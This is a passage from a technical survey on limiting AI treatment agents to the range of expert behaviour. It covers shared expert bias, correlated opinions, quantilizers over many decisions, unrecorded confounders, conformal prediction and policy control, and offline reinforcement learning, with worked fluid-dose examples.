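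Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, discuss the same split in cancer radiotherapy, using terms from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Bias, the average error, corresponds to b, and noise, the unwanted variability, corresponds to s. The mean squared error is bias² + noise². If the best volume is 300 mL, nearly two thirds of the ten doctors' mean squared error is bias. Wahid and colleagues illustrate bias with three oncologists who all outline a tumour too tightly in the same place. Their outlines agree well, but an agent confined to them would always miss the same strip of tumour.

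They recommend measuring how much clinicians differ, and describe how guidelines and checklists reduce the differences. Reducing them can help patients even when the bias remains. If s falls from 362 to 100 mL while b stays at 475 mL, the doctors' typical error (the root mean square) falls from about 597 to 485 mL. But the same reduction in s moves an agent limited by those doctors from the first row of the table to the second.

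### Why more experts don't help

Averaging more opinions cancels individual deviations but does not reduce the shared error. The mean for ten doctors is uncertain by about 362/√10, or 114 mL, and the mean for 1,000 doctors by only 11 mL. The larger survey would establish precisely that doctors give 775 mL on average. A designer who mistook the uncertainty of the mean for the spread of opinion would allow only 752 to 798 mL.

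Shared errors that vary from patient to patient show up as correlation. If one doctor gives a particular patient too much, the others probably do too. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this reduces the value of extra opinions. When n experts have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one expert. For independent experts it would be 1/n. The n experts are therefore worth

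n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten experts with r = 0.5 are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than 1/r, or 2.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between physicians' judgments, which would make ten physicians worth about 1.25 independent ones. This estimate is probably too low, because physicians' judgments also correlate when they correctly recognise which patients are sicker. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing forecasts with true values, and reports an average correlation of 0.39 between experts across 40 panels. At that level, ten experts are worth 2.2 independent ones and 100 are worth 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports almost the same average correlation, 0.391, for language models that grade text, which makes nine models worth 2.2 independent votes.

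A constant shared error doesn't affect the correlation. If every doctor gives every patient 475 mL too much on average, and their remaining errors are independent, r is zero and the formula gives ten doctors an effective number of ten. Broomell and Budescu explicitly assume unbiased judges. A high effective number therefore rules out errors that rise and fall together, but not a constant error that all the doctors learned in training.

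Correlation also makes it more likely that every expert rejects the right answer. A rule based on observed choices then excludes that answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying variables, all 14 are wrong 5 times in 10,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, 150 times in 10,000. Disagreement also becomes a less reliable warning. At least two advisers take each side on about 95% of questions when they are independent, but on only 63% when the correlation is 0.5.

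Agreement also does not show that a panel is right. Across Cooke's 40 panels, which contained 698 experts and made 10,189 forecasts, the level of agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues were more accurate than the others in panels that were accurate overall, but less accurate in inaccurate panels.

Experts make correlated errors because they see the same data and have similar training. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between experts' opinions depends most on how strongly the available measurements correlate with each other. Suppose each doctor relies on one of five measurements, chosen at random, and any two measurements have a correlation of 0.5. Two doctors pick the same measurement one time in five, so their opinions have an average correlation of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, even though neither has influenced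 the other.

Discussion can make shared errors worse. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) found in experiments that people earned less and made larger prediction errors when their group's first estimates shared a stronger bias, even after controlling for each person's own bias. Wahid and colleagues suggest that doctors on a tumour board write down their recommendations before they talk. This preserves whatever independence they have, but can't remove an error they all learned years earlier.

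Adding experts who differ from the group helps more than adding similar ones. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best judge to add is the one who differs most from the others, even if that judge is somewhat less skilled. Suppose a designer combines the closely agreeing doctors, whose mean is 775 mL with s = 100, and an equal number from a tradition whose mean is 275 mL, also with s = 100. The combined mean is 525 mL and the standard deviation is about 269 mL, so with z = 2 the set runs from zero to about 1063 mL and now contains 300 mL. The largest permitted error rises only from 675 to 763 mL.

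Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member's, so a badly biased crowd can be wise. When they reanalysed a study of sports bettors, the crowd was not particularly accurate but still beat its members.

More experts also means more chances of an extreme answer. Suppose one of the ten doctors types 10,000 mL instead of 1,000. The mean becomes 1,675, the standard deviation rises to about 2,946, and the top of the permissible set rises from 1,499 to about 7,570 mL. The median stays at 750. Cooke found such extreme errors common enough that the average error kept growing as more forecasts came in. In an earlier analysis of 49 panels, averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their full probability distributions and taking the median reduced it to 3.8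 times, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on questions with known answers reduced it to 2.2. That last method requires some questions with known answers, and so does learning anything about b.

### Many decisions in a row

A limit that looks tight for one decision can be very loose over a course of treatment. Suppose doctors adjust a drug every four hours for three days, which makes 18 decisions, and 5% of doctors would choose a certain high dose at any given step. A 5% threshold lets the agent choose that dose all 18 times. If a doctor's choices at successive steps were independent, the chance of the doctor doing the same would be 0.05¹⁸, or about 4 in 10²⁴, so no hospital would have a record of such a course.

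Repeating a high dose is worrying because its effects may build up, whereas doctors who vary their doses partly offset one choice with the next. If 30% of doctors prefer the high dose at each step, the probability of it appearing 18 times running is only about 4 in 10 billion, but that rarity alone doesn't make the course dangerous.

Real doctors' choices aren't independent either. If 5% of doctors start with the high dose and have a 90% chance of staying with it at each later step, about 1 patient in 120 receives the whole course. Applying a threshold to each step separately gives the same result for this familiar course as for the unheard-of one.

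A quantilizer has the same weakness. The limit of 1/q times the experts' expected harm covers a single decision. If the quantilizer chooses separately at each of T steps, the factors multiply. Let D₁, D₂, …, D_T be the experts' probabilities of the successive actions in a course, each given what came before. The quantilizer's probability of choosing that sequence is at most

(D₁/q) × (D₂/q) × … × (D_T/q) = (1/q)ᵀ × D₁D₂…D_T

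Its expected harm is therefore at most (1/q)ᵀ times the experts'. With q = 0.1, this limit is 100 times after two steps and 10¹⁸ times after 18. The agent can reach the limit. If q is 0.05 and the score always ranks the high dose first, the agent chooses it every time, which makes a full course of high doses 20¹⁸ times as likely as under independent experts. To keep the factor to 10 over 18 steps, q would have to be about 0.88 at each step, so the agent could discard only the worst-scoring 12% of the experts' choices.

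The factor doesn't grow this way if each step's harm adds to the total and no choice affects later steps. The agent then does at most 1/q times the experts' harm at each step, and so at most 1/q times overall. In treatment, choices usually do affect later steps. For example, fluid given in the morning is still in the body in the afternoon.

Another solution is to quantilize once, over whole courses of action. Carey does this for multi-step tasks, ranking policies by their total score over a complete task. The factor is then 1/q however long the task lasts. But there are far fewer examples of whole courses of action than of single decisions. Carey had 380 recordings of people playing a pinball game, so the best-scoring tenth is only 38 games.

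A designer could also limit the total dose, but shared error then matters more. Suppose the ten doctors' spread applies to each of four successive decisions, the best volume is 300 mL each time, and their individual deviations are independent from step to step. The best total is 1200 mL and the doctors' average total is 3100 mL. The individual deviations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only 362 × √4, or 724 mL, while the shared error adds up to 1900 mL. Limits set two standard deviations either side of the average allow totals from 1652 to 4548 mL, which excludes the best one. Separate limits on each step would allow the best total, but would also allow totals up to 5996 mL. A limit on the total over T steps contains the best total only if |b| ≤ zs/√T, so the shared error per step must be smaller when there are more steps.

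### Patients who look alike in the record

An agent can do harm within the experts' range even when the experts have no shared error. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical database entries. Half have clear lungs and need 1000 mL of fluid. The other half have crackling lungs, a sign of excess fluid, and need 250 mL. Doctors hear the difference through a stethoscope, but nobody enters it in the database. The doctors give the right volume nine times in ten and the other volume the rest of the time. Every patient who gets the wrong volume is harmed.

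Of the 500 patients who receive 1000 mL, 450 have clear lungs and do well, while 50 have crackling lungs and come to harm. Of the 500 who receive 250 mL, 450 have crackling lungs and do well, while 50 have clear lungs and come to harm. The database therefore shows two equally common treatments, each with a 10% rate of harm, and a threshold rule allows both for everyone. If the agent always gives 1000 mL, it harms every patient with crackling lungs, half of the total. The average volume, 625 mL, suits neither group.

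An agent that copies the doctors' frequencies exactly, by tossing a coin between the two volumes, also harms 50% of patients, five times as many as the doctors do. Yet this agent is a quantilizer with q = 1, which should do no more harm than the experts. The proof fails here because it assumes that the agent can see everything relevant that the experts' choices depend on.

More skilled doctors would make the record more misleading. If they never made a mistake, the database would show no harm from either volume, yet the coin-tossing agent would still harm half the patients. If also only 4% of patients had crackling lungs, the other 96% would receive 1000 mL. A 5% threshold would then rule out the only safe volume for the 4%, and the nearly unanimous record would not reveal the danger.

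Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a similar example from driving. Drone footage of a motorway shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the brake lights of the car in front. In a simplified version, a driver who sees the lights always scores 1, while a program that perfectly copies the filmed behaviour scores 0.5 on average. Zhang and colleagues also prove when copying is safe. Roughly, the recorded facts must account for every hidden influence that affects both the expert's choice and the result. A doctor's unrecorded preference for round numbers does no harm if it affects the patient only through the dose.

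Collecting the missing information would be the best remedy, but *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant variable can be expensive or impossible. Researchers can instead assume a limit on how strongly hidden facts influence treatment, then calculate the worst result consistent with the data. Hess, Frauen and colleagues use this approach in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) to look for policies that improve on a baseline such as standard care.

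The answer depends on the assumed limit on how much hidden facts can change the odds of treatment. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) compared policies with and without antibiotics in a sepsis simulation. Its method could still tell which policy was better when hidden facts changed the odds by a factor of up to 5.6, while a simpler method failed beyond 1.75. In the stethoscope example, the odds of receiving 1000 mL are 9 to 1 with clear lungs and 1 to 9 with crackling lungs, which differ by a factor of 81. The simulation assumed that hidden facts affected only one decision in the sequence.

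Over several decisions, an agent can mistake its own guess for a doctor's judgment. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) calls this "latching". Suppose the agent picks 1000 mL for the first dose by tossing a coin. At the next decision, it sees that dose in the patient's history. When doctors chose 1000 mL, the patient had clear lungs nine times in ten, so the agent gives 1000 mL again, and each repetition seems to confirm the last. The patient's response to the first dose could correct the mistake if the agent learns to give it more weight than its own earlier choice. In the paper's experiments, programs that learned by acting and seeing the results could generally correct the mistake when they could see the history. Programs that learned only from the experts' records did so in only some problems.

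## Conformal methods: what a coverage guarantee covers

The rules so far all contain a number that the designer has to choose, such as a 5% threshold, a quantilizer's *q* or the *z* of the worked model. Conformal prediction calculates that number from past cases. The designer chooses the coverage, which is how often the permissible set should contain what an expert would do (say 90% of the time), and the method finds the threshold that achieves it.

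### Calibrating a threshold on doctors' choices

The usual version, split conformal prediction, divides the records into two parts. The designer uses the first part to train a program to estimate how likely a doctor is to choose each volume for a given patient. The second part is for calibration. Suppose it holds 19 decisions. For each one, the designer looks up the probability the program gave the volume the doctor chose, then sorts the 19 probabilities. Suppose the lowest three are 3%, 8% and 11%. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the second lowest, 8%.

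For a new patient, the agent may give any volume that the program rates at 8% or more. If the program rates 250 mL at 4%, 500 mL at 30%, 750 mL at 45%, 1000 mL at 15% and 1500 mL at 6%, the agent may give 500, 750 or 1000 mL.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. With n calibration cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the threshold is the kth lowest probability, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Here, n is 19 and α is 0.1, so k is 0.1 × 20, or 2.

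This works because the choice of the new patient's doctor adds a 20th probability to the list. If the new case is like the old ones, that probability is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest. The set misses the doctor's choice only if the new probability is one of the two lowest, which happens 2 times in 20. This holds even if the program is poor, although a poor program will usually need larger sets.

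The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 20 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new guideline, a different hospital or several decisions about the same patient can all break that assumption. The agent's advice can too, if it changes what doctors prescribe.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With 19 cases, about one draw in 12 would produce a threshold with less than 80% coverage. With more cases, coverage varies less from draw to draw.

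### What 90% leaves out

Conformal sets usually contain possible answers to a factual question, such as which disease a patient has, and higher coverage is then the cautious choice. When the set contains permissible actions, higher coverage is less cautious, because raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the threshold for inclusion and lets the agent do more of the things that doctors rarely do. If 6% of physicians would give the older starch, a designer who asks for very high coverage will probably end up permitting it.

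Coverage also measures only how often the set includes the action the doctor took. In the example, the agent may give any of three volumes, one of which the doctor would have given. The calibration did not measure what the other two would do to the patient, and all three could be harmful, including the doctor's. In the worked model, the closely agreeing doctors average 775 mL with a standard deviation of 100 mL, when the best volume is 300 mL. If their choices follow a bell curve, a 90% set runs from about 610 to 940 mL, so it contains the doctor's choice nine times in ten but excludes the best volume.

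The average can also hide low coverage for particular groups of patients. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have heart failure. If the sets include the doctor's choice for 95% of the other 900 patients but only 45% of those with heart failure, overall coverage is still exactly 90%.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, make the same objection about actions. They study guarantees that a decision will turn out well enough with high probability, and point out that such a guarantee can hold on average even when one action is dangerous, if the other decisions are safe enough. For example, suppose an agent advises 950 patients to wait and 50 to have surgery, and 2% of the first group and 60% of the second do badly. That makes 49 bad results in 1,000, which satisfies a 5% limit.

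Zhu and colleagues require the limit to hold separately for each action. This is difficult because their agent uses the prediction sets to decide who has surgery, so changing the sets to protect surgical patients also changes who those patients are. They calibrate a separate threshold for each action, and their method covers only a finite list of actions. It also needs data on what was actually wrong with each patient, which a record of doctors' choices doesn't supply.

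### Covering the disagreement itself

Stutz and colleagues studied what happens when expert opinion is the only available ground truth. Confirming a patient's skin condition can take invasive and expensive tests, so developers usually ask several dermatologists and treat the most common answer as correct. The test data had 1,949 cases, each with up to six photographs, and 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist ranked the conditions that seemed plausible.

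The researchers turned these rankings into percentages. A condition gets one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, and so on, with ties sharing the points. If one dermatologist ranks eczema first and psoriasis second, and another names only psoriasis, eczema gets 1 point and psoriasis gets 1.5. Out of the total of 2.5 points, that makes eczema 40% plausible and psoriasis 60%.

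The standard method labels this patient's condition as psoriasis, so a set containing only psoriasis counts as a complete success, though it leaves out 40% of the expert opinion. When Stutz and colleagues calibrated sets to contain the top-voted condition 73% of the time, the sets contained on average only 62% of the experts' plausibility. (The abstract gives a target of 72% and a shortfall of 10%.) Some sets left out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, even though experts had listed it.

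Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels at random in proportion to plausibility. The example patient would get the label psoriasis in about six draws out of ten and eczema in the other four. Calibrating on ten such labels per patient raised average coverage of expert opinion to 73%, but it also enlarged the prediction sets from an average of 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

The proven guarantee is weaker than the result. With one label per patient, the usual coverage guarantee of 1 − α holds, but with several, the researchers could prove only 1 − 2α, because labels drawn for the same patient aren't separate cases. For a target of 73%, the proven guarantee is 46%. A variant that sets aside more calibration data restores nearly all of the usual guarantee.

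These versions guarantee coverage of the labels that experts would give if they saw the new patient, not of the patient's true condition. Stutz and colleagues say that guaranteeing coverage of the true condition is impossible when nobody observes the true labels. If every dermatologist takes a certain melanoma for a harmless mole, a set that leaves out melanoma can still have perfect coverage.

Their remedy is clearly an improvement when the list contains diagnoses that a doctor will check, because an extra entry takes some time to check, while omitting a melanoma may be fatal. But when the list contains treatments that an agent may give without asking, each extra entry allows the agent to give the patient another treatment.

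### Learning from choices and planning for the worst

A designer can also infer experts' beliefs from their choices, then look for an action that works under a range of those beliefs. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, use the example of drivers who pick different routes because they have different beliefs about how slow each road is. Since only the routes are recorded, inverse optimization works backwards from them to find the travel times that would make those routes the best ones.

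The classic method makes a single estimate of the costs and recommends the best route under that estimate. Lin and colleagues show that, in one small constructed problem, its recommendation can be worse than the best choice by any amount, depending on how the problem is set up.

Their own method first makes an estimate from part of the data. For each decision in the rest of the data, it considers the cost lists that would make that decision the best one and finds the list closest to the estimate. Doubling every road's cost doesn't change which route is shortest, so the method measures closeness as the angle between the two lists, which depends only on relative costs. It then takes a quantile of these angles, just as split conformal prediction takes a quantile of probabilities. If the 90% quantile is 20 degrees, the uncertainty set contains every cost list within 20 degrees of the estimate.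 The method recommends the route whose highest cost across that set is lowest.

The coverage guarantee is that at least 90% of the time, the set will contain costs that make the next driver's route the best one. Again, this is a guarantee about drivers rather than roads. But Lin and colleagues also bound how much worse the recommendation is than the best route under the true costs. If the set covers every driver, the average loss is at most

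(2 − 2 cos 2α + η + σ)μ\* + (η + σ)μ′

Here α is the angle, η limits how much two cost lists can differ while explaining the same choice, and μ\* and μ′ measure how strongly the costs of the best and recommended routes respond to errors in the list. The remaining term, σ, limits the drivers' shared error, which is the distance between their average belief and the truth. Lin and colleagues assume this limit, which can't be inferred from the routes alone.

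The paper also proves a bound on how bad the recommendation seems to the drivers themselves, and σ doesn't appear in it. Drivers who all wrongly believe the bridge is slow may be happy with a route that avoids it.

In simulations with 1,000 decision makers, the method reduced the true loss compared with the classic method, by 20.1 to 30.4% when choosing routes and by 40.3 to 57.0% when packing the most valuable items within a budget. It reduced the perceived loss by 13.5 to 23.2% across the two problems. With only 160 decisions to learn from, the method had no advantage on routes.

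The simulated people shared only a mild error. The researchers multiplied each true cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, so people overestimated costs by about 25% on average. This average error was the same for every road, so it left the shortest route almost unchanged. The experiments therefore show that the method copes well with individual deviations, but they don't test a shared belief that is wrong about one road in particular.

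### Calibrating on outcomes

If the records show what happened after each decision, a designer can calibrate on those outcomes instead. *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* (Zhou, Orfanoudaki and Zhu, 2025) estimates the probability that a person's proposed decision is not the best one. Suppose a planner proposes a schedule for buying electricity tomorrow. The method works out which prices would make that schedule the best. A model then draws a plausible set of prices, and its past errors are used to calculate how wide a margin around the draw must be to contain the real prices a given share of the time. If a 70% margin just fits inside the region where the schedule is best, the estimated risk for that draw is 30%. If the draw falls outside the region, the risk counts as 100%. The final figure is an average over several draws, and the guarantee holds only on average.

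This calculation does not depend on how many planners would have proposed the same schedule, so a decision that every expert favours can get a high risk score.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply the same principle to an agent's whole policy. Their method mixes two policies. The safe reference policy breaks some rule or causes some harm no more often than the user will tolerate. A developer has trained the optimized policy to score well but has not yet tried it. Data from the safe policy determine how far the mixture may lean towards the optimized one.

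For each action, the mixture takes the lower of the optimized policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then scales the results to add up to 100%. A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimized policy. The cap resembles the quantilizer's limit of 1/*q*, except that a quantilizer's designer picks *q* without any data on harm.

Suppose the ten doctors supply the safe policy, and an optimized policy gives 1500 mL to 80% of patients. The table shows the share of patients who would get each volume.

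| Volume | Doctors | Optimized | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mL | 10% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 500 mL | 30% | 4% | 30% | 16% | 10% |
| 750 mL | 20% | 4% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| 1000 mL | 30% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| 1500 mL | 10% | 80% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Estimated harm | | | 5.9% | 9.8% | 16.7% |

At β = 2, the scaling raises the agent's rate of choosing 1500 mL to five times the doctors' rate, so the agent can overuse an action by more than a factor of β.

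The bottom row comes from 100 invented records. Three of the 30 patients who received 1000 mL came to harm, as did two of the ten who received 1500 mL. At β = 0.5 the agent would give 1500 mL twice as often as the doctors, so each of those two harmed patients counts double. Each of the three at 1000 mL counts one and a third times. The weighted total is 8 harmed patients in 100. The method then adds one imaginary harmed patient with the largest weight, here 2, which raises the estimate to 10 in 102, or 9.8%.

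If the user tolerates 10%, the method tries β = 0.1, then 0.5, then 2, and stops at the first failure, which is 2, so it chooses 0.5. The order matters because harm doesn't always rise steadily with β. A designer who estimated the harm at every setting and took the boldest one that looked safe would tend to pick a setting whose estimate was too low by chance.

The agent can calculate the mixture directly when there are five volumes, but not when an action is a whole paragraph or a protein. For those actions, it uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimized policy and computes a ratio, which is β times the safe policy's probability divided by the optimized policy's. It keeps the action with probability equal to that ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1. At β = 0.5, it keeps a draw of 1500 mL only one time in 16 and always keeps the other four volumes. When β is small, it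 is more efficient to draw from the safe policy and use the inverse ratio.

The theorem states that expected harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α)ε

where α is now the tolerated harm, B is the worst possible harm in one case, and ε measures how much the chosen β would change if one calibration record were replaced by another. If harm counts as 0 or 1, the tolerance is 10% and ε is 0.02, the limit is 11.8%. The theorem requires exact weights, which are too expensive to calculate over many rounds, so the researchers approximate them. Both policies must also give some probability to the same actions, so the optimized policy can't introduce an action that the safe policy never takes.

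### Three tests of risk control

The first experiment by Prinster and colleagues tests a related method for choosing a threshold, not the control of a policy. They took answers to medical questions from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, already split into separate claims, and removed the claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. Stricter filtering can increase that share. If an answer has ten claims and the only false one has high confidence, keeping just the two most confident claims could raise the false share from 10% to 50%. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the average false share at or below every target. It also kept at least as many true claims as the older methods did.

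In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, which covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and health care use. The researchers invented a rule that made some records off limits. With a tolerance of 20%, policy control held violations to that rate while the program's predictions improved. In some cases, the predictions were better than those of a program without the limit.

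The third experiment imitated protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a test function rejected those that broke its rules. Without control, over 80% of the model's proposals were soon invalid. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

These results show that the method can keep a measured violation rate near its target while an agent improves. A 60% failure rate is acceptable only because an invalid string of symbols does no harm. None of the safe policies came from experts who disagreed.

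### What recorded harm can reveal

Calibrating on harm rather than on agreement can expose an error that experts share. Suppose 8% of doctors give the older starch, and their records include later kidney injuries. A set calibrated on the doctors' choices may permit starch no matter how many injuries follow. Under policy control, each injury counts against any mixture that gives more starch, so the permitted β falls.

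The method can also show that the doctors themselves exceed the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues note that a user can check this by testing the smallest β, which reproduces the safe policy. If that test fails, the assumption that the starting policy is safe is doubtful. The algorithm still falls back on that policy, so the user has to notice the warning and act on it.

Much depends on what the records contain. If the database ends when patients leave hospital, kidney failure a month later doesn't count.

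Hidden information causes a worse problem. Prinster and colleagues assume that the safe policy's probabilities are known, which is reasonable when the safe policy is a program. But doctors may act on things that the database omits, and reweighting can't correct for that. In the stethoscope example, the reweighted estimate of the harm rate from giving everyone 1000 mL would be 10%, when the true rate is 50%.

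The guarantee is an average over patients here too. Prinster and colleagues say it is more informative for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population than for judging whether one action is safe for one patient. The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble past ones.

### When a large set means asking for help

So far a larger set has meant more freedom for the agent, but some robots treat it as a warning. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes a system called KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several possible next steps and conformal prediction narrows them to a set. The robot carries out the step if only one remains, and asks a person if there are more. A robot told to fetch "the cup" from a table with two cups would probably have both in its set, so it would ask which one.

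*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) deals with an expert whose behaviour changes. The robot predicts the expert's next movement, keeps an interval around the prediction, and adjusts the interval whenever it sees what the expert does. With a target of 90%, a movement outside the interval widens it nine times as much as a movement inside narrows it, so the width settles where about one movement in ten falls outside. If the expert responds only a fifth of the time, each adjustment can be five times as large to compensate. Once the interval is wide enough, the robot asks for help.

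This method doesn't need exchangeability, but its guarantee applies to the average over a long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot tasks are short.

In a test with a simulated arm that carried a cup to a target, the new method immediately raised the expert's share of control from about 20% to about 60% when the expert switched to a different target. The expert's share stayed near 30% with an older method, which asks for help when several copies of the program disagree. On a real arm that wiped a whiteboard, the new method also asked for help more often when the human teacher changed from straight strokes to a zigzag, and it learned a clearer zigzag.

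Both tests treated the expert's new behaviour as correct by definition. The interval measures how far the robot's actions are from the expert's, so if the expert picked up a bad habit, the robot would also ask more questions for a while, learn the habit and then stop asking.

A set can also be wide either because experts disagree or because the program predicts them badly, and its width doesn't show which. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) avoids this problem by ignoring the actions and measuring how unfamiliar the situation is. The program requests a label only if the distance from the current situation to the nearest ones the expert has already labelled exceeds a conformal threshold. An agent that worked this way would ask only in unfamiliar situations and treat expert disagreement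 in familiar ones as permission to act, much as the pessimistic imitator does.

On simulated robots, Firouzkouhi and colleagues' method matched or exceeded the expert's performance with up to 96% fewer requests than a method that asks about every situation. The expert answered after each run, so the experiment showed a reduction in training effort but did not test whether asking prevents harm. The researchers concede that exchangeability fails in training because the program visits different situations as it learns. Their threshold is therefore useful for adjusting how often the program asks, but it carries no strict guarantee.

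### People choosing within a machine's set

A program can instead set the bounds within which a person chooses. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed a system that gives an expert a set of possible answers and accepts only an answer from that set. A smaller set makes the question easier but is more likely to leave out the right answer. In simulations, such sets could make experts more accurate.

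In a study with 2,751 participants, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*) found that people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could always choose an option outside it.

That is an average, and some people do worse. If the set leaves out the right answer, someone who would have chosen correctly alone must choose a wrong one. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define this as harm and show how to keep it below a chosen rate. Using predictions from two earlier human-subject studies, they found a tradeoff between limiting this harm and improving accuracy.

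Conformal sets aren't always the best ones to offer people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, where an expert is right 60% of the time when choosing between the second and third. Conformal prediction can't offer that pair because it adds answers in order of the program's confidence, so any set that contains the second answer also contains the first. The best it can do is offer all three, and the expert is then right 49% of the time. A set that contains the right answer more often can lead to worse decisions if it also contains a wrong answer that people tend to choose. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that there is still no clear account of how these sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

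These studies all involve single answers, but Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a series of actions in a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, the player chose one burning square on a 10-by-10 map to put out. A trained program scored every burning square, and the player could choose only squares whose scores were within a margin ε of the best. The player could choose any burning square at ε = 1 and had practically no choice at ε = 0.

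The researchers recruited 1,600 people, who played 16,000 games with different margins. At the best margin, around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the program alone, although the program was far better than unaided people. The 2.31% gain is small, but it shows that the players' choices improved results even within a narrow set.

This system doesn't use a coverage guarantee. The researchers chose the margin, ε, by how much of the forest survived, not by how well the program agreed with the players or the players agreed with each other. This is easy in a toy game, where every fire ends within minutes and bad settings hurt nobody. Finding the best margin this way in a hospital would mean treating some patients under margins that turn out to be worse.

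## Simulation experiments: keeping a learned policy close to recorded behaviour

Researchers mostly test offline methods on simulated robots, mazes and video games, where a bad policy cannot hurt anyone. They also write the scoring rule, so they can run a finished policy and see how well it performs, which nobody can do with a hospital database. This lets them measure how much a policy gains or loses by staying close to the behaviour it learned from.

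### Why untried actions look good

Most offline programs learn a value for each action in each situation, meaning the total reward they can expect if they take that action now and choose well afterwards. They learn it by repeating the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the program would choose there. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The records supply everything except a′ and its value. If no doctor gave 3000 mL in situation s′, the program can only extrapolate that dose's value from other doses.

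The extrapolation may be too low or too high, but the program picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose five doses are equally good and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the five estimates will be about 12 points too high on average, and the update carries this error back into the estimates for the earlier decisions that lead to that dose. A program that could act would try the overrated dose and correct its estimate from the result, but an offline program can't run that test.

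Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how serious this is with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two copies of the same learning program trained on identical records at the same time, but only one controlled the robot and so produced the records. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, a program learned from a million steps by an expert. Nothing kept it to the expert's actions, and it soon drifted to ones the expert never took because their estimated values were higher. It failed to learn the task despite the good demonstrations.

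### Early remedies

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, BCQ, lets the program choose only among imitated actions. A model trained on the records proposes several actions that the recorded people might have taken, a second model may adjust each one slightly, and the program takes the one with the highest value. Rare actions are more likely to appear when there are more proposals. With 10 proposals, the 1500 mL that one of the ten doctors chose appears at least once 65% of the time. With 100, even an action that 1% of doctors take appears 63% of the time. Without the adjustment, a program that draws N proposals takes any given action at most N times as often as the imitation does, the same cap as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/N.

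Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite world without chance, a version of this rule does at least as well as the recorded policy from any recorded situation. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several other offline methods of the time on Atari games, using records from a single policy, and found that they did worse than that policy. A version of BCQ did better than the other offline methods.

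Another approach is to permit any action but penalise the program for departing from the records. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a general version called BRAC, which subtracts a penalty equal to a weight times the divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy. The penalty can apply only when the program picks its current action, or it can also be included in the value estimates, so that the program avoids actions that would lead it to depart from the records later.

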